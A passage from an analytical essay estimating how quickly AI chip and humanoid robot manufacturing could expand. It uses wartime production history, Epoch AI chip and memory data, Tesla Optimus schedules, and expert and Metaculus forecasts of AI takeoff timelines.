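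Extreme complexity still slows production. According to CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?*, the most advanced American missiles take 25 to 51 months to manufacture. New designs add further delay. *AAF Aircraft of World War II* records that all the planes the US air force flew in the war were in production or development before Pearl Harbor, and that planes rarely went from conception to combat in less than three years. A build-out starting from a robot that companies already know how to make could avoid most of the development time.

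Idle capacity probably made the wartime figures faster than a robot build-out would be. About one American worker in seven was unemployed in 1940, and factories had room to add shifts. Russia's recent ammunition production gives a rough idea of how much idle capacity matters. Its output of large-calibre rounds rose from 400,000 in 2021 to 3.5 million in 2023 and 7 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian shell production reaches 7 million annually, 17 times pre-invasion levels*. Output therefore grew by a factor of 3.0 a year in the first two years and 1.4 a year in the next two. Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia expands large-calibre ammunition production and stockpiles for potential future conflicts* attributes the first increase mainly to idle plants returning to work, and the second to new investment.

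Governments in the Second World War could also force companies to change what they made. Before Pearl Harbor, no car company would convert its plants unless its competitors did the same, for fear of losing its place in the market. The US government resolved this by stopping passenger car production after January 1942. If robots were very profitable, companies might convert without being ordered to, because the first to switch would gain an advantage. High profits are less likely to replace the government's power to decide who gets scarce steel or machine tools, since rival robot makers would bid against each other for them.

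Denain and Rivière point out that demand for robots that can replace manual workers could be far larger than demand in any of their cases. This is clearly true of the shell and drone cases, but less clear of the Second World War, which took more than a third of American output at its peak. With greater demand, companies could afford to build more factories at once, use more suppliers for each part and work round the clock. But during the Second World War, a new aircraft factory took 18 months to produce its first acceptable plane, even though the government paid for most of the new plants and demand exceeded supply.

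A similar lag would lower the forecast for humanoids. If production grows at the old rate of 2.5x a year in the first year after the shock, and at the faster rates only in the next two, the world would be making 6 to 15 million humanoids a year at the end of 2030, instead of 9 to 34 million. That is close to the range Denain and Rivière reached by counting parts. This adjustment is too large if the historical multipliers already include a slow first year, as they may for some of the six cases.

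## Capacity added since 2022: AI chips and humanoid robots

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off a large build-out, which makes it a more direct precedent for an AI threshold than wars or epidemics. Demand for AI chips has exceeded supply for most of the time since. John Dinsdale, chief analyst at Synergy Research Group, told CIO Dive that spending on the largest data centres and the capacity added each quarter had both "ballooned" since the release.

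Few people could have identified the trigger at the time. Estimates from Epoch AI imply that Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, sold about 152,000 of them in the first quarter of 2023, fewer than the 221,000 it sold in the third quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Sales passed the earlier level only in the second quarter of 2023. Nobody had agreed beforehand which capability would count as the threshold, and analysts still choose different dates. Epoch AI measures the rise in capital spending from the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. A forecaster who waits for a jump in robot orders before declaring the threshold reached could also be several months late.

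Epoch AI measures AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same number of operations per second. The table shows this measure alongside packaging capacity (explained below), capital spending (mostly on chips and data centres) and Nvidia's revenue.

| Year | AI chips sold, in H100-equivalents | Nvidia's computing revenue | Packaging capacity at year-end, wafers a month | Capital spending by the largest cloud companies |
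|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.28 million | $11 billion | – | – |
| 2023 | 1.3 million | $39 billion | 13,000–16,000 | – |
| 2024 | 5.3 million | $102 billion | 35,000–40,000 | About $250 billion |
| 2025 | 9.7 million by September | $111 billion by October | 65,000–75,000 | Nearly $500 billion |
| 2026 | – | – | 120,000–140,000 (forecast) | $720–740 billion (company plans) |

Epoch AI took the revenue figures from Nvidia's accounts, and each year's figure covers the financial year ending the following January. The packaging figures up to 2025 are Epoch AI's summary of industry estimates, and the 2026 forecast is from the research company TrendForce, as quoted in TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*. The spending figures for 2024 and 2026 come from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) and cover Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The 2025 figure, from Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler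 capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*, also includes Oracle.

The chip counts overstate growth in 2024 because Epoch AI's data on AMD, Amazon and Huawei start that year. Sales by Nvidia and Google alone rose 3.1-fold in 2024, while the totals in the table rose 4.1-fold.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Google's partner Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google chips in the third quarter of 2026, about half the computing power that all the chip designers in the data sold in the same quarter of 2025.

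### How much of the growth was physical

Better chip designs account for some of this growth. Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia make it possible to separate the effect of better designs from that of increased manufacturing.

| Third quarter of | Chips sold | Large logic dies in those chips | Computing power, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 221,000 | 221,000 | 74,000 |
| 2023 | 400,000 | 400,000 | 343,000 |
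| 2024 | 1.07 million | 1.07 million | 832,000 |
| 2025 | 1.03 million | 1.92 million | 2.37 million |

Nvidia sold slightly fewer chips in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, but nearly three times as much computing power. This is partly because each chip in its Blackwell generation contains two large logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*).

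Over the three years, computing power rose 32-fold and the number of dies rose about ninefold. Nvidia's suppliers therefore roughly doubled their output of silicon every year, and the rest of the increase in computing power came from better designs. Packaging capacity grew at a similar pace, by a factor of about 2.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025.

Doubling every year is close to the growth rate of Soviet tank production in the Second World War, and well below that of American fighter plane production. If humanoid production started at 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 and doubled annually, it would reach 1.6 million a year three years later. That is near the bottom of the range that Denain and Rivière call clearly achievable. Robot parts are much easier to make than advanced chips, so robot makers might do better. But chip designers benefited from a huge industry that was already making chips for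 other products, and robot makers may lack that advantage.

### From packaging to memory, and back

The extra AI chips made in 2023 came from plants that were already running, since a new plant takes two to three years to build. Even in 2024 and 2025, the four leading American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used only about 11% of the world's most advanced logic wafers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Most of the rest went into phones, personal computers and networking equipment. When AI chip designers needed more wafers, they could outbid the makers of those products.

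They had no such reserve in packaging. To work at full speed, a logic die needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside it. TSMC joins the two on a thin layer of silicon wiring in a process called CoWoS. Few customers other than AI chip designers used CoWoS, and in late 2024 and early 2025 the four companies took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output.

As TSMC added capacity, their share fell to between 80% and 85%, and memory became the binding constraint. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all HBM, and in the second half of 2025 the four designers bought nearly all the HBM these companies could produce. The designers' spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about two-thirds of the increase. Epoch AI estimates that the whole HBM market was worth about $32 billion in 2025. VoxBooster cites a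 forecast of $55 billion for 2026, though rising prices may account for some of that growth.

Memory makers have responded by converting lines that made ordinary memory, which moved the shortage to other products. Samsung's analysts expect world smartphone shipments to fall by more than 10% in 2026, according to CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026). Samsung has already sold its entire 2027 output of HBM4, the latest generation of high-bandwidth memory. It expects shortages to last into 2028, partly because later generations need larger dies and more layers of metal, which take up more factory capacity.

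The memory shortage is now forecast to end later than previously expected. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected it to continue through 2027. In October SK Hynix said it would last through 2030 because new plants take a long time to build, according to TechRadar's *'Supply shortage to persist through 2030'*. Memory companies benefit when customers fear a shortage, but customers have committed to long-term agreements covering more than half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026). Some have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines and their lithography machines.

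Packaging became scarce again. TrendForce had expected TSMC's shortfall to narrow from about 20% of demand in early 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year. But in July TSMC's chief executive called capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*), and by October the company was reportedly considering a price rise of up to 20%. Capacity is tight partly because the main processors in servers now use similar packaging. Testing equipment also handles fewer chips because each one takes longer to test. A Blackwell chip reportedly takes three to four times as long as the previous generation, and its successor, Rubin, could take up to seven times as long.

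A constraint can therefore return after suppliers fix it if demand grows or the product changes. Robot gearboxes could become scarce again if manufacturers switched to more complex hands.

Shortages of electricity and finished data centres are harder to see in these figures, because Epoch AI counts chips when suppliers deliver them, which can be well before anyone switches them on. Chip sales are therefore a good measure of how fast factories expanded, but they can overstate how much computing power is usable. Some signs of these shortages appear in company accounts. UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* reports that Microsoft spent $45 billion in the third quarter of 2026 instead of the planned $50 billion, because other companies were late in delivering cloud capacity it had ordered.

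### Forecasts and what followed

In December 2025, forecasters widely expected capital spending by the five largest cloud companies to exceed $600 billion in 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025). Epoch AI extrapolated the 70% annual growth since GPT-4 and got $770 billion. By October 2026, four of the five companies planned to spend a combined $720 to $740 billion. Oracle, the fifth, would need to spend only $30 to $50 billion for the total to match Epoch AI's figure.

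The same method was too optimistic about chips. In early 2026 Epoch AI fitted a trend to sales since 2022 and found growth of 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. Its later data show capacity growing 2.6-fold in the most recent year. The fitted trend included the surge of 2023, when designers were drawing on existing plants and moving to a much better chip. Over three years, growth of 2.5-fold a year multiplies output by about 16, less than half as much as the earlier trend would. Extrapolating from growth in the first year after a threshold is likely to produce a similar error.

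Suppliers' own plans, by contrast, were too low. By July 2026, TSMC expected to need 1.9 times as much chipmaking equipment as it had originally estimated, according to one of its executives. Forecasts of its 2027 packaging capacity rose too. In July, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) gave an expected minimum of 200,000 wafers a month, and by October one industry estimate put the target at 227,000. A forecaster who had treated TSMC's early plans as the limit of what it could build would have been badly wrong. However, the higher figures are still plans, and the wait for packaging equipment, once three to six months, is now as long as eight.

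### Will growth slow after 2028?

The sharpest dispute about chip supply is whether this growth can continue beyond 2028. Vladimir Nesov, in *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), argues that it can't. He expects manufacturers to struggle to keep increasing annual chip output after about 2028, because they will run short of skilled workers and of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. He expects a second slowdown around 2032, when companies will be retiring old chips almost as fast as they install new ones.

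An invented example shows why the second slowdown comes several years after the first. Suppose chips last five years, and production doubles every year until 2028 and then stays level. The number of chips in use still grows by 48% in 2029, because the chips dropping out are from the much smaller production of five years before. Growth then falls to 30%, 20% and 11%, and stops in 2033. (Nesov expects production to keep rising slowly, so his version is less abrupt.)

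Commenters on his essay expected supply to respond. One pointed out that Nvidia has already planned new generations of chips up to 2028, with better packaging and memory to follow. The same commenter thought that TSMC, which ran short of clean-room space for 2026 and 2027, would avoid repeating the mistake for 2028 and 2029. Google and Chinese companies could also fill gaps that Nvidia left. *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (Shilov, 2026) describes TSMC's expansion as unprecedented, which supports the view that supply will respond.

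Nesov replied that the main constraint was the number of EUV machines, not clean rooms. Transistors are barely shrinking any more, so a better chip needs more silicon, and each new manufacturing process needs more EUV steps per wafer. So the computing power made each year would grow little faster than the number of EUV machines, however many buildings TSMC put up.

The 11% figure allows a rough check of his date. If AI's use of advanced silicon doubles every year from 2025 and total capacity stays the same, AI's share reaches 88% in 2028 and 100% in 2029, when there are no other customers left to outbid. If total capacity grows by 25% a year, AI's share reaches 100% about a year later. After that, AI's use of advanced silicon can grow only as fast as total capacity.

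This supports Nesov's claim that growth will slow, but how much it slows depends on chip design. Between 2022 and 2025, the computing power of Nvidia's average die rose by about 55% a year. If that continued and silicon output grew by 25% a year, total output of computing power would still almost double annually. If improvement per die fell to 20% a year, total output would grow by 50%. The commenters' case depends on improvement per die staying at about 55% a year, while Nesov's depends on it falling to something like 20%.

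Funding could limit growth before the supply of machines does. Growth of 70% a year would take the five companies' spending from $770 billion in 2026 to $3.8 trillion in 2029, more than 3% of the world's current output. Amazon, Google and Meta together already spent $45 billion more than they took in during the third quarter of 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. Oracle expects its own spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029. SpaceX, by contrast, plans to increase its investment from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027.

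Estimates of build-out time depend on which of these limits applies. A slowdown caused by investors losing patience would be weak evidence of how fast factories could expand after a threshold that made AI far more profitable, whereas ASML's inability to build enough EUV machines would still limit growth after the threshold. A shortage of money can also become a shortage of capacity if manufacturers build less because they fear a glut. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises the risk of future overcapacity in memory, which gives manufacturers a reason to expand cautiously even while they are sold out.

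### Humanoid robots before the threshold

Companies are building capacity to make humanoid robots before the robots can do most manual work. The research company Omdia counted about 13,300 shipments in 2025, according to TMTPost's *订单排到2027年，谁在支撑人形机器人的“量产元年”？*. The other published counts are 7,000 and 20,000. Of the robots Omdia counted, the Chinese companies Unitree and AgiBot made about 5,500 and 5,200.

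*China's robot rush* (Chen, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley first forecast shipments of 14,000 humanoid robots in China for 2026, then raised its forecast to 28,000 in January 2026 and 50,000 in June. The Japanese bank Nomura expects 40,000 to 50,000, and the Chinese research company GGII expects 62,500.

Production in the first half of the year made these forecasts look plausible. AgiBot built its 10,000th robot in March and its 15,000th by June. That is about 5,000 robots in three months, nearly four times its average rate in 2025. If it kept up that rate all year, it would build more than the 10,000 to 15,000 robots that Nomura expects from each of the two leading companies.

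Morgan Stanley expects China to ship 446,000 humanoids in 2030, up from an earlier forecast of 262,000. The new forecast implies growth of about 1.7-fold a year from 2026, or a doubling every 15 months. Denain and Rivière's projection for the end of 2027 requires much faster growth.

The rising numbers are weak evidence that robots are becoming useful, because few buyers want them for work. Nomura breaks down expected 2026 shipments as follows.

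| Buyers or uses | Share of shipments |
|---|---|
| Consumers | About 30% |
| Performances and entertainment | About 30% |
| Governments, mostly to collect training data | About 20% |
| Education | About 15% |
| Commercial and industrial work | 3–5% |

If China ships 50,000 humanoids, only 1,500 to 2,500 will go to commercial and industrial users. The Financial Times, cited in the discussion of *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, gives a different breakdown, with education and research making up about three-quarters of Chinese demand. Some of those buyers are government-backed training centres that sell their data back to the robot makers. Both accounts suggest that most sales don't depend on the robots' ability to replace workers.

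Many of the robots are also small and cheap. Unitree's average price fell from about 593,000 yuan in 2023 to 166,000 yuan in 2025, and in 2026 its R1 model started at 29,900 yuan (roughly $4,000). Morgan Stanley expects full-sized machines to make up 30% of shipments in 2026 and 70% in 2028. A factory that makes small robots for shows can't necessarily make a machine strong enough to lift boxes all day, so total shipments overstate the capacity that would be useful after the threshold.

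Some of today's demand could disappear before then. Companies have found that they can collect much of their training data without robots, for example from cameras worn by people, at about a fifth of the cost. According to 赵 in *特斯拉加速量产，中国厂商集体抢跑，人形机器人的“电车时刻”要来了？*, Nomura describes a mix of about 90% robot-free data and 10% robot data as becoming standard, and expects data collection to need fewer robots. Factories mostly prefer wheeled robots, which are more stable than legged ones.

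If companies are preparing to build the wrong product, parts suppliers have the least to lose, because a wheeled robot still needs joints in its arms and a production line for precise gearboxes can supply parts for several designs. China's leading maker of strain-wave gearboxes has orders booked into 2027. Early investment in parts production would shorten a build-out even if the final robot looked quite different from current ones.

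Assembly plants are further ahead of demand. The American company Figure has shown that its production line can finish a robot every hour, or almost 9,000 a year if the line never stopped. Yet it expected to ship only about 500 to 1,000 in 2026, so it has to pay for the spare capacity until demand catches up.

A commenter on Nesov's essay expected investors to fund mass production of robots well before it became profitable, as they had with data centres. Nesov answered that data centres also existed before ChatGPT, but spending on them approached a trillion dollars a year only some years after each one clearly made money. The record so far fits both views, since robot makers are expanding ahead of the threshold, but from a tiny base. Denain and Rivière consider 10 million robots a year plausible worldwide by the end of 2030, after a demand shock. Even Morgan Stanley's forecast for China in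 2030 is only about 4% of that.

Humanoid robots and AI chips would also compete for memory. Micron estimates that a humanoid could need 200 gigabytes or more. At 200 gigabytes each, ten million humanoids would need as much memory as 7 million of Nvidia's B300 chips. Robots could use a cheaper kind than the HBM in AI chips, but the same manufacturers make both, and one of them, SK Hynix, expects to be short of capacity until the end of 2030.

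### Tesla's schedule for Optimus

Tesla has the most ambitious plans of any humanoid maker, and it has already missed some of its dates.

| When stated | Plan or forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026, by Elon Musk | Production starts in late July or August 2026 | It started in October |
| June 2026, by Nomura | About 1,000 robots a week in September | Production had not started by then |
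| June 2026, by Nomura | 15,000 to 35,000 robots in 2026 | Very unlikely |
| October 2026, by Musk | 20,000 a week by the end of 2027 | Not yet due |
| December 2026, by Musk | Large-scale production around the last quarter of 2027 | Not yet due |

Tesla would have had to average more than 1,100 robots a week to make even 15,000 between the start of October and the end of December. New production lines rarely start near their intended rate.

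Estimates of the factory's capacity also differ widely. In June 2026 Nomura reported that Tesla had raised its target for the line in Fremont, California, from 50,000 robots a year to about 70,000, and would add a similar line in Austin in 2028. By December the company was aiming for a million a year at Fremont alone, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026). That matches Musk's 20,000 a week. Nomura based its forecasts partly on orders in the supply chain, so the 70,000 figure is a better guide to what Tesla was preparing to build at the time.

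A delay of about two months in starting production is minor by the standards of wartime factories, but going from the first robots to 20,000 a week in about 14 months would be much more unusual. Ford's Willow Run bomber plant took almost two years to go from its first delivery to peak production. Tesla would also need parts. If Optimus used as many planetary gearboxes as the humanoid design that Denain and Rivière examined, making a million robots a year would take twice as many gearboxes as the world now makes.

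## Expert judgement, forecasting questions and scenarios

Experts can consider factors that growth models and parts counts leave out, but few give both a threshold date and a build-out time, the two numbers a completion date requires. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when AI will automate AI research, which is a threshold date. Timothy B. Lee, in his debate with Ajeya Cotra, gives a build-out time but no start date. Vladimir Nesov's essay on self-improving AI gives both. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and is one of Lifland's co-authors, has separately guessed how fast superintelligence could produce robots.

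| Forecast | Threshold | Threshold date | Build-out time | End point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | AI that can sustain itself without people |
| Lee | Working prototype of a robot with human abilities | Not stated | 10 to 20 years | 100 million to a billion robots |
| Nesov | Robots useful for most work | 2030–2034 | 3 to 5 years | Robot industry on the scale of today's car industry |
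| Kokotajlo | Superintelligence | Not stated | About 1 year | A billion robots a year |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 | Not part of the forecast | Not part of the forecast |

### Cotra and Lee on AI without people

Cotra and Lee debated when AI could sustain itself without people. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee's median is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance of never happening. He allows 10 to 20 years for the build-out alone, so he would doubt Cotra's date even if an engineer demonstrated a suitable robot tomorrow.

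Lee's build-out time is not especially slow. Suppose manufacturers make 10,000 of the new robots in the first year and double production every year, about as fast as Nvidia's suppliers expanded their silicon output after 2022. They would have built 100 million robots after about 13 years and a billion after about 17. If they started at 200,000 a year, reaching those totals would take 9 and 12 years. If they started at 200,000 and production grew 3.5-fold a year, the low end of Denain and Rivière's range for a demand shock, they would reach 100 million in under six years.

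Subtracting 10 to 20 years from Lee's 50 puts the prototype roughly 30 to 40 years away. This estimate is rough because medians don't subtract exactly and self-sufficiency requires more than a large number of robots. Still, it suggests that he and Cotra disagree more about the threshold than about how fast factories can expand.

Lee thinks today's robot bodies are inadequate. A human hand can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. A human body can also work for decades, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two and need repairs after a few days. Cotra thinks software is the main obstacle, as she believes it was for self-driving cars. If she is right, thousands of usable robot bodies already exist. Binder agrees with her because he expects any AI that can do every remote job to be able to operate a robot. Lee grants that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most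 tasks, perhaps after people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs.

His caution comes partly from reporting on delivery robots. Six years before the debate, he watched Starship's wheeled robots deliver lunches at a university and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still far from everywhere, even though he thinks the hardware needed no major breakthrough. The example shows how slowly a working robot can spread when each delivery earns little. It is weaker evidence about a robot that could replace a full-time manual worker, because buyers would pay much more for it.

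Repair matters to both stages. A robot that breaks every week may not be worth buying, so poor reliability delays the threshold. It also slows the build-out, because the number of robots in use is roughly annual production multiplied by average working life. Ten million robots a year would sustain a fleet of 30 million if each lasted three years, but fewer than 200,000 if each broke after a week and nobody could repair it.

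Lee also doubts that AI would know how to run every factory. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because so much depends on what particular workers know about particular machines. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work because automating it is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. Lee's example applies best to self-sufficiency, because in an ordinary build-out the experienced workers would still be there to teach. Even then, TSMC's trouble staffing its first Arizona fab suggests that this knowledge spreads slowly.

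The two also disagree about how many people an AI-run economy would need. Lee expects specialised machines to take over 95% to 99% of a job and a person to do the rest, such as carrying parts to the machine or repairing it. Those people would have to be on site, whether at a mine in Chile or up a telephone pole, so he thinks the economy would need tens of millions of them. Cotra thinks thousands could plausibly be enough.

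Either number rules out self-sufficiency, but industry could still expand quickly. If machines did 99% of the work, the same workforce could support up to a hundred times as much production. Even if Lee is right that self-sufficiency is 50 years away, physical output could multiply long before then. He also accepts that AI could in theory run a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost.

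Cotra gives some weight to a path that doesn't need humanoid robots, in which superintelligent AI directs laboratory research on tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Estimates based on gearboxes and factory floors would then be of little use for predicting the build-out time.

Lee would take a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, as a sign that he was wrong. Shipments are now rising quickly, but so few of the robots go to commercial or industrial work that I don't think the rise should change his mind much yet. Cotra would like someone to map the AI supply chain and track how many people it needs. She guesses that it needs tens of millions today.

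In *What (and how far off) is self-replicating capital?*, Trammell proposes measuring self-sufficiency with existing American input-output tables. The measure is the share of spending on a product, excluding taxes, that goes to the owners of capital instead of workers when the money is traced back through every supplier. Suppose a robot sells for $100, and its maker pays workers $30, keeps $20 and spends $50 on parts. If the parts makers pay workers $20, keep $30 and buy nothing, the capital share is 50%. A fully automated supply chain would score 100%. Computers and electronics score 40%, with no upward trend.

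That is some evidence against Cotra's date, but the measure depends on prices as well as on automation. A chip company that raises its profit margin increases the score without replacing any workers. If machines took over most tasks and the remaining workers earned much more, the score might hardly change.

### Nesov's chain from 2028 to 2050

Nesov's *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* gives dates for each stage, which makes it unusually easy to check.

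| Stage | Length | Completed by |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates the building of its own successors | – | 2028–2032 |
| Robots become useful for most work | 2–3 years | 2030–2034 |
| Industry converts to making robots | 3–5 years | 2034–2039 |
| Automated industry grows about a thousandfold | About 10 years | 2044–2050 |

Adding up the shortest and longest estimates for each stage gives a range of 2043 to 2050, almost exactly his final range. The thousandfold growth in the last stage comes from ten doublings of about a year each.

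In Nesov's scenario, the AI reasons quickly but learns slowly. It gains deep new skills only by training a new model, which takes weeks to months, mostly spent on computation. Nesov expects growth in computing supply to slow after 2028 and again around 2032, so the AI could not speed up its own learning much until robots had built far more chip plants. With a thousand times as much computing, it could then do centuries of research in months, and he thinks it would find a way to superintelligence if nobody already had.

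The chain is therefore an upper bound on how long superintelligence will take if nobody discovers a better method first. Nesov gives a 50% chance that takeoff happens by 2032, before most of the chain has happened, so his 2050 date is many years later than his best guess. He does not expect takeoff later than 2060 unless a ban, pause or other disruption delays it.

The last stage of the chain is too fast for an upper bound, because it assumes a doubling time of one year, which is near the middle of the estimates from growth models. A cautious limit should use a slower one. If the automated industry doubled every two years, as solar panels and electric cars have done, the last stage would take 20 years and end between 2054 and 2060. Binder's doubling time of 2.2 years, for an economy in which people consume a substantial part of the output, would move the later date to 2062.

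Most of the replies about robots concerned investment before the threshold. One commenter accepted the dates as an upper bound but expected early funding to bring mass production forward by a few years. Another said that robotics was already a $50 billion industry, five times its size 20 years earlier, and that optimists expected it to reach $2.5 trillion by 2035. Nesov replied that this was close to his own view, since he expects the robot industry to match the car industry, with $2 trillion to $3 trillion in revenue, between 2034 and 2039.

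Reaching $2.5 trillion by 2035 would take growth of more than 50% a year, compared with about 8% a year over the past two decades, so the optimists are also forecasting a sharp break from the trend. Early investment could shorten the conversion stage, but it would not speed up the later doublings. Even if companies finished the conversion before robots became useful, the chain would end only three to five years sooner.

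### A billion robots within a year

In reply to Todd's estimate based on car factories, Kokotajlo guessed that production would reach a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence. For a world without superintelligence in which countries mobilised to build robots as they had for the Second World War, he guessed that production would grow roughly tenfold each year, from 10,000 to a billion in five years. Someone pointed out in reply that wartime industry had not kept up tenfold growth for that long. The fastest of Denain and Rivière's six cases, American synthetic rubber, grew 4.65-fold a year.

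The slower guess is close to the three to five years Nesov allows for the conversion stage, in which robot production reaches the scale of the car industry. Todd estimated that factories on that scale could make about a billion robots a year. Much of the apparent gap between Kokotajlo's one year and Nesov's 2050 therefore exists because the two forecasts start from different kinds of AI and run to different end points.

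Kokotajlo imagined that a superintelligent AI could study the records of companies such as Tesla and Boston Dynamics and produce a plan within a week. Carrying it out might take six months and raise production to a million robots a year. Production would have to double every month to grow from Denain and Rivière's base of 200,000 to a billion a year within 12 months.

Construction records offer little support for that speed. A new robot factory in China takes six to nine months to build even with unlimited money, and converting wartime car-engine plants to make aircraft engines took about 23 months. A better plan would avoid many mistakes, but the machine tools for the next factory would still have to be made before anyone could install them. Kokotajlo called his figures wild guesses and said he found it easier to imagine things going faster than slower.

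### The AI Futures Project's forecasts and scenarios

The November 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues is mainly about a superhuman AI researcher. This is roughly the point at which a company would prefer automated researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

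The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. Their simple extrapolations now put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028.

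In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects that AI performs much worse in practice than on benchmarks. From June to October, the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than the AI Futures Project had predicted in its earlier scenario, AI 2027. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, the company METR studied, so Naam's evidence and METR's may be compatible.

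Some build-out estimates count from these milestones, while others barely depend on them. If AI that outperformed experts arrived at the end of 2027, Binder's four-year estimate would put the first doubling of electricity at the end of 2031. Lee's 10 to 20 years would not start then, because he counts from a working robot. Earlier arrival of such AI should bring his completion date forward only to the extent that it helps engineers build that robot sooner.

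AI 2027 combines an early threshold with a very fast build-out. In the version where people successfully align AI, space colonisation begins at the very end of the 2020s or in the early 2030s, a few years after the intelligence explosion. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. When AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028, and others on the team expected it later.

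In the successor scenario, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team recommends this treaty and intends the effects it describes as predictions of what would happen if it were signed.

Its growth forecast is still very high. The AI Futures Project's economic model has world GDP rising about 200-fold during the 2030s, according to a footnote that a reader quoted. (The footnote reads "200x orders of magnitude", but this must be a slip, because it also gives a 200-fold rise in wealth per person.) That growth averages 70% a year, or a doubling every 16 months, which is close to the doubling times in Binder's model.

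In the scenario, governments hold growth below what is technically possible by severely limiting AI progress and robot production and by confining AI-assisted growth to closely monitored special economic zones (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing Plan A*, 2026). The 200-fold figure is therefore lower than the team would expect without these limits, and is not an estimate of how fast factories could expand. *A Short Summary of AI 2040* praises the plan overall but faults it for not explaining its forecasts of robotic automation in more detail.

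### What economists expect

A survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked economists to forecast AI progress and its consequences separately. They gave a 47% chance that a scenario of moderate progress would best match the world in 2030, and a 14% chance that one of exceptionally rapid progress would. If progress were rapid, they thought GDP growth and wealth inequality could increase greatly, and the share of people working or looking for work could fall sharply.

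This is the right structure for a build-out forecast, but GDP growth is a poor proxy for the number of factories or robots. AI could raise GDP through software and office work while robot production stayed small.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, has a scenario of extreme change in which GDP is 32% higher by 2030. That is well above most economists' estimates but is less than half of one doubling, which is far too low for anyone who expects the industrial explosion in AI 2027.

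### Robot questions on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, hosts a robotics series by Epoch AI. In early December 2026, the site's robotics questions included the following.

| Question | Estimate | Forecasters | What it mostly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will general-purpose robots be able to build a small house on their own? | August 2032 | 16 | Threshold |
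| Will an organisation or state launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 80% | 31 | Investment |
| Will Russian or Ukrainian forces deploy a million unmanned ground vehicles in one year before 2031? | 25% | 53 | Production |
| Will a military deploy at least 5,000 four-legged robots in an active conflict zone before 2031? | 50% | 85 | Usefulness |
| What share of the world's high-precision reducers will Chinese companies ship by the end of 2030? | 67% | 11 | Location of suppliers |

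Some of these groups are too small to rely on heavily. The date for building a house also looks optimistic, because assembling flat-pack furniture was still at the earliest research stage in February 2026. A robot could do most manual tasks without being able to build a house alone, so the threshold of most manual tasks could be reached earlier.

The 80% forecast for a $500 billion project implies that forecasters expect money to be plentiful, since building enough new plants to make cycloidal reducers for 10 million humanoids a year would cost only a small fraction of $500 billion. But a project announced in 2030 would add little production before 2031, and companies or governments might announce one whether or not robots had become capable.

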